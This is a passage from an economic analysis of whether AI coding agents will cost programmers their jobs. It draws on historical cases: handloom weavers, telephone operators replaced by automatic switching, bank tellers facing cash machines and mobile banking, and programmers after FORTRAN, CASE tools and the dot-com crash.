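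Machines may not have started the collapse. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, dates the weavers' distress to the early years of the power loom. Perhaps high pay had attracted too many people into weaving. The book adds that low wages delayed adoption of the loom, since replacing weavers saved little money. The two accounts are compatible if high pay in the 1790s encouraged inventors and low pay later made mill owners slower to buy the looms.

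Meanwhile, according to Lebergott's comparison with Britain, employment in cotton mills there rose from about 260,000 around 1840 to about 580,000 around 1910. Even if the number of software jobs grows, a programmer with twenty years' coding experience may find that employers want different skills or will pay less.

Cheap yarn made weaving the bottleneck in cloth production, which raised weavers' pay during their golden age and gave inventors a reason to automate weaving. Cheaper code has similarly made code review the bottleneck at many companies. Experienced reviewers may become more valuable for a while, but their pay also increases the incentive to automate review, which companies are already trying to do.

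### Is demand for software near saturation?

The optimistic view is that demand for software still has a lot of room to grow, as demand for cloth did when most people had one set of clothes. Willison (2024), a programmer, suggested that cheaper code might greatly increase demand for custom software, and with it demand for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is far from any ceiling. They note that people can only eat so much food, while the amount of software has grown about a millionfold. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code.

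This is good evidence that people want more software, but it does not show that the elasticity is above 1. Much of the past growth happened because computers became cheaper and spread into phones, cars and offices, not because programming became cheaper. Managers also usually fund their most valuable ideas first, so many of the projects that companies have shelved may not be worth building even at half the cost.

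The opposing view is that users and companies can absorb only so much software. People have limited time for apps, so a new game mostly takes hours away from an old one. A hospital that buys a new records system has to train its staff, transfer its data and endure months of disruption, and cheaper programming does not change that. If the program is 40 percent of the total cost of the switch, halving its price cuts the total by only 20 percent. If hospitals respond strongly to the total cost, with an elasticity of 2, they will buy 56 percent more systems. Each system takes half as much programming, so programmers still lose about 22 percent of the work.

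Fortune (2026) raises a similar doubt about legal memos, financial models and other office work, because companies may already be getting most of what they need. It notes that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even though the accounting industry as a whole grew.

A reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software would settle much of this disagreement, but the people making these arguments do not supply one. Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic without giving a number. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, questions whether demand is price-sensitive at all. Economists who model software have to borrow figures from elsewhere. For example, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) measures how easily one software package can replace another with a value of 1.5, taken from a 2005 study of video games and consoles.

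*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how price affects the amount of text that developers' AI tools process per request. The estimates range from a 0.12 percent fall to a 0.19 percent rise for each 1 percent increase in price, so the direction of the effect is unclear. Developers use these tools to make software, and demand for software itself may respond to price very differently.

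An elasticity above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a general labour market in which firms can fill positions with either people or AI. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and more of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring than from dismissals. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but in the second, firms grow enough to keep almost everyone employed. These results are simulated, not measured, but they show why the break-even elasticity can be well above 1 when AI also does part of the additional work.

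Different kinds of software are probably at different points on Bessen's curve. Small businesses that use spreadsheets because custom programs cost too much are still near the beginning, while the market for phone apps looks close to saturated. Overall, software seems more like cotton than cars, because its uses vary widely in value, from a bank's payment system to a script that someone runs once. On Bessen's curves, such variation means that the elasticity of demand starts lower and falls to 1 while much of the potential demand is still unmet. An elasticity somewhat above 1 therefore seems more plausible for software than the 3 or more that steel and cars had at first.

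Demand for software could also become less responsive to price as software gets cheaper. On the fitted curve, the elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 to 1 as output per hour rose about ninefold, which took decades. Coding agents could in principle cut costs that much in far less time, but they have not come close yet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as much code but only 30 percent more releases. Even a full 30 percent rise in programmers' productivity in delivering software would be a small move along the curve, so how demand responds to much cheaper software is still largely untested.

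All of this depends on people still doing part of the work. Bessen examined 271 occupations from the 1950 census and found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. In 2019 he expected AI to keep automating only parts of most jobs for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks. Coding agents have made that expectation less safe for programmers than for most other workers. If agents eventually did the whole job, including deciding what to build and checking that it works, even strong demand for software would create no work for programmers.

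## Telephone operators replaced by automatic switching

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand. Automatic switches later took over nearly all of that work for local calls, making operators an example of what can happen when a machine does almost an entire job. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traces both the women who lost these jobs and the young women who would have taken them a few years later. Many of the women who lost their jobs were worse off ten years later. The younger women were about as likely to work as young women had been before automation, though often for lower pay.

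### One of the most common jobs for young women

A caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines or passed the call to a colleague who could. At busy times, some operators handled 800 to 1,000 calls an hour. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, wanted young high school graduates with a pleasing voice, good eyesight and an even temper. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but it was tiring, and as many as 40 percent of operators left in a year.

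In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because so many left each year, about 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

With automatic switching, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses down the line, and machinery at the telephone exchange used them to complete the connection. AT&T's engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

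| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | AT&T telephones with dial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% | almost none |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69% | almost none |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28% | 60% |

The telephone network grew so fast in the 1920s that the number of operators rose by 35 percent, even as AT&T moved a third of its telephones to dial service. A national count in 1930 would have shown little of what was happening to operators in the cities that had switched.

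### Comparing cities that switched at different times

AT&T's regional companies converted the network to automatic switching one city or exchange at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected these dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, which usually switched all at once, and found that 261 of them had switched by 1940.

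Like the study of Craigslist and newspapers, this one compared changes in cities after they adopted automatic switching with changes over the same years in cities that had not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the economists adjusted for city size in each census year. Before the switch, young women's employment, schooling and marriage rates had followed similar paths in both groups. The comparison could still be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where jobs were plentiful, but the results did not change when the economists adjusted for expected local job growth.

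Following individual operators was harder. The census recorded each woman's occupation every ten years, but most women changed their surname when they married. The economists linked the records through FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They followed about 27,000 operators, roughly one in six, to the next census. Women whose relatives research family history may differ from other women, so the economists gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

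### What the next generation did instead

The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as it adopted automatic switching. Yet the share of young women with a job of any kind barely changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points from about 40 percent. The table shows the change in the kinds of work they did.

| Change in share of working women, in percentage points | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
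|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Shares have to add up to 100 percent, so some of this growth is automatic. But if women had spread evenly across all other occupations, restaurant work would have grown by only about 0.06 percentage points.

Typists earned about as much as operators and restaurant workers earned less, so the youngest women did worst. For the whole group aged 16 to 25, typical pay in the occupations they held was about 1 percent lower after automation. Only about 1.5 percent of working women in the group had lost the chance of an operator's job, so the loss for each of them could have been large.

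The employment figure also has a margin of error wide enough that employment could have fallen by as much as the entire loss of operator jobs, though this is unlikely. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work is better evidence that young women found other jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross think these jobs appeared because other employers took advantage of the supply of young women whom telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have begun hiring a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The economists found no sign that pay fell in these occupations, though with their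 data they could not have detected a change smaller than about 10 percent.

Recovery depended on local conditions. Young women's employment fell after automation in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also had more trouble replacing the lost jobs.

### What happened to the existing operators

Many operators would have left within ten years anyway, usually to marry. Even so, operators whose city changed to automatic switching were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be working as operators at the next census, a drop of about a third. Very few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry.

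Women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of operating, lost the most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the jobs this age group lost. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Among women of all ages who still worked, the switch raised the likelihood of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. Their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less than those of comparable operators in other cities.

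Census data collected every ten years don't show what happened to operators between censuses. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau, a government agency, reported on 78 operators in two cities a year after they had lost their jobs. Telephone companies had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries, which leaves 27 in neither group. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

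### Why the switch took until 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial exchange thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took just as long.

AT&T's tests of automatic switching in the early 1900s showed no real savings over operators, who were fast and accurate. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, small rural companies automated long before AT&T did in the big cities because they had trouble keeping an operator on duty around the clock.

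*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains that the rest of the telephone business was also built around operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. In large cities, a telephone number was an exchange name followed by four digits, and callers could not dial a name until AT&T put letters on the dial. AT&T also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach customers to dial and win regulators' approval. Preparing a single exchange took two to three years.

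Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such connections delay automation. Suppose a department's work costs 1 unit when it does not fit well with the switchboard. The cost falls by β if the department and the switchboard use the same technology, either both manual or both automatic. Automating either one saves α/2. The cost per unit is then:

- everything manual: 1 − β
- only the switchboard automatic: 1 − α/2
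- everything automatic: 1 − α − β

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, automating the switchboard alone would raise the company's cost from 0.80 to 0.85, while automating everything would cut it to 0.50. But automating everything requires a large investment, so it pays only where there are enough calls.

Big cities adopted automatic switching first because operators' work became much harder as a city's network grew, so replacing them saved far more money. A network with *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 telephones have about a billion. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed adoption in the remaining cities.

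A 2026 column in Semafor, a news site, cites this history as reassurance and predicts that most of today's workers will keep their jobs. The reassurance is limited because the change was slow only nationally. The switchover in any one city took a few minutes, and the slow national rollout did not help an operator in Lawrence in 1924.

Software companies are adopting AI much faster than AT&T adopted dialling. A coding agent needs no new building or regulator's approval, and it works on existing programs. The model's middle case resembles many software companies today, where agents write code that people still review by hand. This suggests that the gains, and the job losses, could grow quickly once companies reorganise review and release around agents.

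### Why software entrants may have a harder time

When automatic switching replaced telephone operators, existing operators bore most of the loss, while people entering the workforce found other jobs. In software, by contrast, the first signs of harm are in the hiring of junior developers.

The contrast is partly due to what was measured. Entrants also lost access to telephone operating, where the number of young operators fell by more than half. They come out well in the study because Feigenbaum and Gross also looked at whether they had found other work. A fall in junior hiring in software corresponds to the drop in young operators, but it does not show what the people who would have become developers are doing instead.

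With 40 percent of operators leaving each year, a telephone company that stopped hiring would have lost 78 percent of them in three years, about the cut AT&T's engineers expected. However, companies had to keep hiring because the switchboards needed a full staff until the night of the switch, and they even took on temporary operators for the last months. A software company can hand work to agents gradually and shrink as people leave, so its experienced developers are safer than the operators were.

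For today's entrants to do as well as the young women of the 1920s and 1930s, other occupations that suit them would have to be growing, and AI would have to leave those occupations mostly alone. Office work was expanding fast when AT&T adopted automatic switching. About 20 percent of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did in 1950. Automatic exchanges could not type letters, so typing remained open to women who could no longer become operators. The biggest obstacle for today's entrants is probably that AI can also draft reports and analyse data, the obvious alternatives to programming for someone with a computing degree.

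The other jobs would also have to pay well. A computing graduate who ends up waiting tables counts as employed, but has lost far more than a teenager who did the same in 1930 instead of working a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most modern automation to be slow enough for young people to change their studies in time. Coding agents came into wide use in less time than it takes to earn a degree, so many recent graduates had too little warning to do that.

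A healthy job market would help, as the Depression cities show. Fortune (2026) reports that white-collar employers are trimming staff after hiring too many people following the pandemic, and that many graduates are out of work or in jobs below their qualifications. But another Fortune (2026) article reports that Salesforce, a business software company, is hiring 1,000 graduates and interns, and that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 software engineering interns in 2026, about as many as in earlier years, though internships are not permanent jobs.

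Even if entrants find good work elsewhere, the software industry would have trouble finding experienced developers, who usually start as junior ones. The Federal Reserve researchers cited by Fortune propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising companies that give entry-level workers more to do. These measures are meant to keep young people in the occupation, whereas the young women of the 1920s and 1930s recovered by moving into other ones.

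## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Economists often cite bank tellers as workers whose jobs survived a machine designed to do them. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the number of tellers did not fall. Then customers began to bank on their phones, and nearly half of all teller jobs disappeared. Optimists about AI sometimes leave out this later decline. US Vice President J. D. Vance, for example, told an interviewer that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented, which is no longer true.

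### Why cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers

Bank tellers cash cheques, take deposits and hand out money, and cash machines do the most common of these tasks. A US bank first installed one in 1969, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, but customers took time to trust them. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes Citibank's $50 million investment in the machines in 1977, when most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller. The machines caught on because they worked at night and cost the bank 27 cents per transaction, compared with $1.07 for a teller. The US had 31 cash machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000.

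Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave what became the standard explanation of why tellers kept their jobs. Cash machines reduced the staff a branch needed, so branches became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial services. Bessen applies the same account of rising demand to cloth, steel and cars.

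On these figures, with 43 percent more branches and 35 percent fewer tellers in each, urban banks would have employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988.

### How much of the branch growth came from deregulation

Bessen's teller numbers appear to include all branch staff. Hannan and Hanweck (2008) estimated in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve paper, that the average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees in total in 1988 and a little over 13 in 2004. They called the calculation rough because it relied on census counts that group branches by size. Thirteen is probably far too high for tellers alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 600,380 tellers in May 2008, and the Cato Institute, a think tank, puts the number of commercial bank offices that year at 90,117, which works out to fewer than seven tellers per office.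 Cash machines probably did reduce the number of tellers per branch, but the widely quoted drop of more than a third does not measure that reduction.

Much of the growth in commercial bank branches also came from acquiring existing branches, not from opening new ones that cash machines had made worthwhile. Hannan and Hanweck found that commercial banks had 39 percent more branches in 2006 than in 1988. Over the same period, savings associations, a type of bank that mainly made home loans, lost many of their branches, often because commercial banks acquired them. The combined number of branches rose by only 12 percent.

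Changes in the law explain part of the remaining growth. In 1975 only 14 states let banks open branches anywhere in the state. By 1990 all but three did, according to Jayaratne and Strahan in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*. A federal law, the Riegle-Neal Act, let banks open branches across state lines from 1997.

Hannan and Hanweck estimated the effect of state branching rules with the same kind of comparison as the Craigslist study, using more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and adjusting for population, income and competition between banks. Permission to branch statewide was associated with about 10 percent more branches in cities and 5 percent more in rural areas. In Illinois, which had tightly restricted branching, the number of banking offices rose by 66 percent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 percent for commercial banks nationally.

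A 10 percent effect is large next to total growth of 12 percent, but it applies only to places whose rules changed after 1988, so it cannot account for most of the national increase. It probably also understates the full effect of deregulation, because the Riegle-Neal Act affected most of the country at once, and this kind of comparison largely misses such changes.

The number of customers and their incomes also grew. Hannan and Hanweck estimated that cities with 10 percent more people had 7 percent more branches, and that cities with 10 percent more income per person had 6 percent more. Between 1988 and 2005 the US population grew by 21 percent and total real income by nearly 66 percent. Applying these local estimates to the whole country is crude, but it implies that branches should have increased by about 38 percent. The actual increase was about a third of that. Cheaper branches are therefore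 not needed to explain the growth.

Cash machines may still have helped branch numbers grow. Growth was fastest in the markets where staff per branch fell most, as would be expected if Bessen's explanation is right. But Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that smaller staffs caused the growth, and new branches may have been smaller because banks were putting many of them in supermarkets.

Tellers are a weaker precedent for programmers because part of the demand that protected tellers came from a growing population and the end of old legal restrictions. No law limits how much software a company may build, so programmers can't expect a similar boost from deregulation.

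### What happened when customers stopped visiting

Teller employment peaked around the time the iPhone appeared. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of employers, starting with *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

| Year | Tellers |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2008 | 600,380 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2023 | 340,820 |
| 2025 | 329,480 |

The number of tellers fell by 46 percent from its peak, recorded in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, to 2025. *Tellers*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupation guide, projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035.

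Customers still had to go to a cash machine, often at a branch, and they needed a teller for anything the machine could not do. A banking app lets them check balances, move money, pay bills and deposit a cheque by photographing it, all from home. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits deposit by photograph partly to a 2003 law, the Check 21 Act. A law passed in 2000 had given electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones. Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company Vanguard, reports in *Vanguard Chief Economist* that the share of customers who named branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025.

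In the jobs formula, the cash machine reduced labour per branch, which opening more branches could offset. Mobile banking reduced the number of branches customers wanted, and cutting the cost of running a branch does little to protect teller jobs when customers have no reason to visit.

Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the United States had more than 90,000 bank branches in 2010 and has lost about 20,000 since. Banks closed more than 4,000 in 2020 alone. Their longer paper, *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), compares branches of the same bank to see which ones it closed. It scores each neighbourhood by how readily its residents were likely to move their savings for better interest rates, based on characteristics such as age, income and education.

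In recent years banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the neighbourhoods most sensitive to interest rates, and under 2 percent in the least sensitive. People in the most sensitive neighbourhoods also tend to adopt digital banking early, and mobile phone location data showed that they visited branches less often. This is good evidence that digital banking drove many of the closures. Other causes included the pandemic and, according to research that Narayanan and colleagues cite, the low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, which made deposits less profitable.

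Branch closures account for less than half of the fall in teller jobs. By 2023 the country had lost about 22 percent of its branches but 44 percent of its tellers, so the average remaining branch had roughly 28 percent fewer tellers.

Teller numbers fell by an average of 3.3 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, and banks may have managed much of this decline without dismissals. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year to replace tellers who leave, or about 8 percent of all teller jobs. A bank that lost tellers at that rate could have shrunk at the average pace by leaving some of those positions empty.

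### Oks's argument and the objections to it

Oks, who writes about technology and economics, concludes that workers lose their jobs mainly when a new way of doing things replaces the old one, and much less when a machine takes over some of their tasks. Cash machines fitted into a system of branches, which continued to create work for people. Mobile banking made both branches and tellers unnecessary for most customers.

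Oks expects the same of AI. A company that puts an AI system into a job designed for a person will run into constant obstacles, because the work around that job also assumes a person. Its productivity gains will disappoint and few people will lose their jobs. Large job losses will come when companies organise themselves around AI from the start, possibly with no human employees at all. Schickling likewise thinks AI is still in its cash machine phase, but he is more optimistic about what follows and expects new kinds of work to appear.

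A reader of Oks's essay objected that many Americans were already banking online by 2005, on computers. If new ways of banking caused branches to close, closures should have started then, but Hirtle (2005), in *The Impact of Network Size on Bank Branch Performance*, noted that branches were still multiplying. *How the iPhone Is Changing Banking*, an opinion piece in American Banker from about 2012, argues that online banking led many people to predict the end of the branch, but that habits changed only once customers could bank anywhere on their phones. That fits the dates, but so does a slower shift in which customers got used to online banking over fifteen years and phones then completed the change. Narayanan and colleagues group phone and internet banking together, so their results cannot separate the two.

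The job figures also fit the iPhone explanation less neatly than Oks suggests. Oks writes that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007 and that the financial crisis did not cause the decline, but Oks counts only full-time tellers (332,000 in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022). The official headcount, which includes part-time staff, fell by 64,000 between 2007 and May 2011, when banking apps were new (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*). That loss of about 16,000 jobs a year was nearly as fast as the 17,000 a year lost from then until 2023. The recession probably caused some of the early losses, and phones probably caused most of the later ones.

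Telephone operators are a counterexample to the broader claim. Automatic switching took over a task without changing the telephone service much, yet it eliminated most young operators' jobs. Connecting calls was most of an operator's job, whereas tellers had other useful things to do. Schickling makes an exception for occupations like this, which are built around a narrow set of activities. Computer programmers are closer to that exception than software developers are.

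It is also hard to tell beforehand which kind of change a technology will bring. Cash machines, telephone dials and banking apps all shifted work from employees to customers. Oks's distinction explains the history of tellers well, but a bank manager in 1977 could not have used it to predict which technology would lead banks to close branches.

### Software needs met without developers

For programmers, the equivalent of mobile banking would be customers no longer needing a program. Suppose a regional manager at the insurance company wants to know which repair shops charge the most for similar damage. Today the manager might ask the development team for a reporting tool. An AI system with access to the claims records could answer the question directly. It might write a short program and then discard it, but no developer would design, review or maintain anything. A customer could also send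 photographs of a damaged car to an AI system that files the claim, and the insurer might never need the phone app.

This goes further than a restaurant owner building an inventory program with AI, because a manager who gets an answer has no software to maintain. The owner's program may need repairs or outgrow the owner's skills, which could eventually lead to paid work for a developer.

A high price elasticity would not protect developers from this change, just as cheap branches did not protect tellers. People who can get their reports by asking will not buy a reporting tool because its price has halved. People could want far more computing than they do now and still order fewer programs.

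The underlying systems would still need developers, at least at first. The AI system can answer the manager only if the claims records are accurate, secure and open to the right people. A tested program is also better than a new request each month for tasks that must give the same result every time, such as payroll. Mobile banking moved work towards developers too. Oks notes that banks hired them to build the apps, along with customer service staff to handle problems. The work most at risk is probably simple apps, reports and internal tools that, like the teller's window, mainly help people get at information stored elsewhere.

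The evidence that this has begun is mostly indirect. Anthropic's finding that people in other occupations succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers suggests that many users could manage without a developer. But those people were still making and running software, so the finding doesn't show that anyone got what they needed without it. Feedbagel's *AI automation anxiety*, which summarizes an Oxford professor's article, describes only a forecast that AI will create a "self-service economy" in which customers do tasks that employees used to do. Oks and Schickling both judge that companies are still fitting AI into existing ways of working.

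Schickling's evidence for this is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has held up. That is weak reassurance, because teller employment peaked in 2007, just as the technology that would replace tellers went on sale. Schickling's figures on how customers prefer to bank would have been a better guide to the decline that followed. The equivalent figures for software would measure how often people ask an AI system for something they would previously have requested from a development team or bought as a subscription.

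## Programmers through earlier automation and offshoring

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s, and in the 2000s US companies also began sending much of it abroad. The number of Americans who make software for a living still grew greatly, despite several forecasts that the occupation would disappear. But employment in the narrower occupation of computer programmer, which mainly involves turning other people's designs into code, has fallen by about half since 2000.

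### What compilers took over

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or a shorthand for it, spelling out every small step. In April 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, a language closer to ordinary mathematics. Its compiler translated programs into machine instructions. One line of FORTRAN could calculate a root of a quadratic equation, which otherwise took separate instructions to fetch each number, do each multiplication and store the intermediate results. Although one quantity appeared twice in the formula, the compiled program calculated it only once.

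Backus, who ran the FORTRAN project at IBM, reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that one FORTRAN statement replaced seven machine instructions on average. A contract programming company that kept careful cost records spent about a quarter as much on each working instruction with FORTRAN as it did by hand. FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones.

By 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the IBM computers that could use it, a larger share than the 47 percent of code that developers in the JetBrains survey credited to agents. The two figures measure different things, because a FORTRAN programmer still wrote every line of the original program. Still, since 1958 a machine has been able to produce most of the code without putting programmers out of work.

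Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that many programmers thought nobody could automate efficient programming, because earlier tools had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. The FORTRAN team's 1954 report, by contrast, predicted that the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic".

Programming by hand had made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem on a computer. If it was three-quarters, cutting the programming cost to a quarter of its earlier level would lower the total cost by about 56 percent. Each problem would also take only a quarter of the programming work, so users would have to solve four times as many problems to keep the same number of programmers busy. For lower prices alone to produce that increase, the price elasticity of demand would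 have to be about 1.7, or about 3 if programming was half of the cost.

Demand for programs grew far more than fourfold, but FORTRAN was only one reason. In 1958 its users had 66 IBM machines between them, but computers later became cheap enough for every office. FORTRAN did make some new projects possible. Users writing a chess program and a geometry theorem prover in it told Backus that the work would have been virtually impossible in machine language.

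### Forecasts that programmers would disappear

In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize, wrote that the programming occupation was more likely to "become extinct" than to become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes this prediction in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), and considers it bad career advice both then and now.

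*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026) collects more examples. The committee that designed the business language COBOL in 1959 and 1960 wanted it to look like English so that more people could program. In 1981 a British company sold The Last One, a product that generated code from menu choices. Its creator expected it to be the last program a person would need to write. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". The specialist it interviewed cited tools that halved development time and American students' declining interest in computer science. Gorelik, who teaches in a computer science department, sees the same loss of interest among students today.

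Perhaps the most influential forecast came from James Martin, a computing author. In his 1982 book *Application development without programmers*, which Willison quotes in a piece of the same name, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that there were ever fewer programmers for each computer, so most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers". This turned out to be true, as most people who use a spreadsheet never ask a programmer for anything. The number of programmers also grew, which was consistent with his forecast because the number of computers grew so much faster.

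In the late 1980s, hopes for automating software development centred on computer-aided software engineering, or CASE. One tool would record what the customer wanted, another would help design the program, and a third would generate code from the design. Butler Cox (1991), a British consultancy, reported that suppliers advertised tenfold productivity gains and error-free programs, but most organisations that bought the tools struggled to find any benefit.

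The US Defense Department planned a contract that could be worth a billion dollars or more to install computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools throughout its software operations. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against it in *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993). It found little evidence that the tools improved productivity or quality, and no vendor had published a controlled study to support its claims. Industry experts estimated that CASE failed in 80 percent of the organisations that tried it, because the tools did not work together, staff had too little training and nobody had agreed on standards. In organisations that worked chaotically, the tools could make things worse.

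Programmer employment grew in the years of these forecasts. The US had more than 300,000 computer programmers in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak of the internet boom, according to *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025).

These failed forecasts are not equally useful as evidence about AI. CASE mostly did not work, so it is not evidence of what happens to programmers when automation succeeds. Compilers, spreadsheets and database languages did work and are better precedents, but they all arrived while computers were spreading quickly to new users.

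### The split between programmers and developers

Employment in the two official occupations, programmers and developers, diverged after 2000. The table shows annual figures for full-time employees from a US government household survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED as *Employed full time*. The series for developers ends in 2019.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | All computer and mathematical occupations |
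|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 3,051,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 2,790,000 |
| 2007 | 485,000 | 872,000 | 3,117,000 |
| 2011 | 411,000 | 990,000 | 3,296,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 | 4,009,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 4,947,000 |
| 2022 | 422,000 | no figure | 5,733,000 |
| 2024 | 325,000 | no figure | 5,970,000 |
| 2025 | 352,000 | no figure | 6,297,000 |

Rogelberg reported in March 2025 that the number of programmers had fallen to its lowest level since 1980, although total US employment had grown by nearly 75 percent over the same period.

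Part of this decline is probably due to relabelling. Employers who once advertised for a programmer now advertise for a software engineer, often to do much the same work. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a computing history site, suggests that new categories such as web developer explain why the number of programmers fell after 2000.

Relabelling seems to explain only part of the fall in the number of programmers. Three-quarters of the fall between 2000 and 2019 came in the first three years, when the number of developers did not rise. If employers had only been changing job titles, the number of developers should have risen by about as much as the number of programmers fell. Job losses among developers could have hidden some relabelling in these years, but most of the early loss of programming jobs looks real.

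Relabelling also cannot explain much of the growth in developers. According to FRED, there were about a million more developers in 2019 than in 2000, but only 264,000 fewer programmers. Even if all 264,000 had been relabelled as developers, that would account for only a quarter of the growth. Combined employment in the two occupations grew by 53 percent.

The level of programmer employment is far less certain than the trend. The household survey found 352,000 full-time programmers in 2025, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 92,230 that May in its survey of employers. The labour economist Levanon notes that the employer survey takes occupations from company payrolls, not from workers' descriptions of their jobs. The household survey, which relies on those descriptions, counts nearly four programmers for every one in the employer survey. Gorelik overlooks this difference, giving 425,000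 programmers for 2019 from the household survey and 121,200 for 2024 from a count based largely on employers, which makes the recent fall look about three times as steep as it was.

There was a smaller fall, however, between 2022 and 2024, when the household survey's count of programmers dropped by almost a quarter after a decade close to 425,000. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Washington Post that the jump in programmers' unemployment looked "at least partly like an early, visible labor market effect of AI". The count recovered slightly in 2025, and total employment in computing was higher than ever.

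Levanon adds that totals like these can hide job losses. The same technology that removes some technical jobs creates others, because companies need people to build and install it. The number of developers can therefore grow while programmers and testers lose work.

### The dot-com crash

The early losses came after investors stopped funding internet companies. Share prices collapsed in 2000 and many of the companies closed. According to FRED, employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell by 9 percent, or 273,000 jobs, between 2000 and 2002. It passed its 2000 level in 2007.

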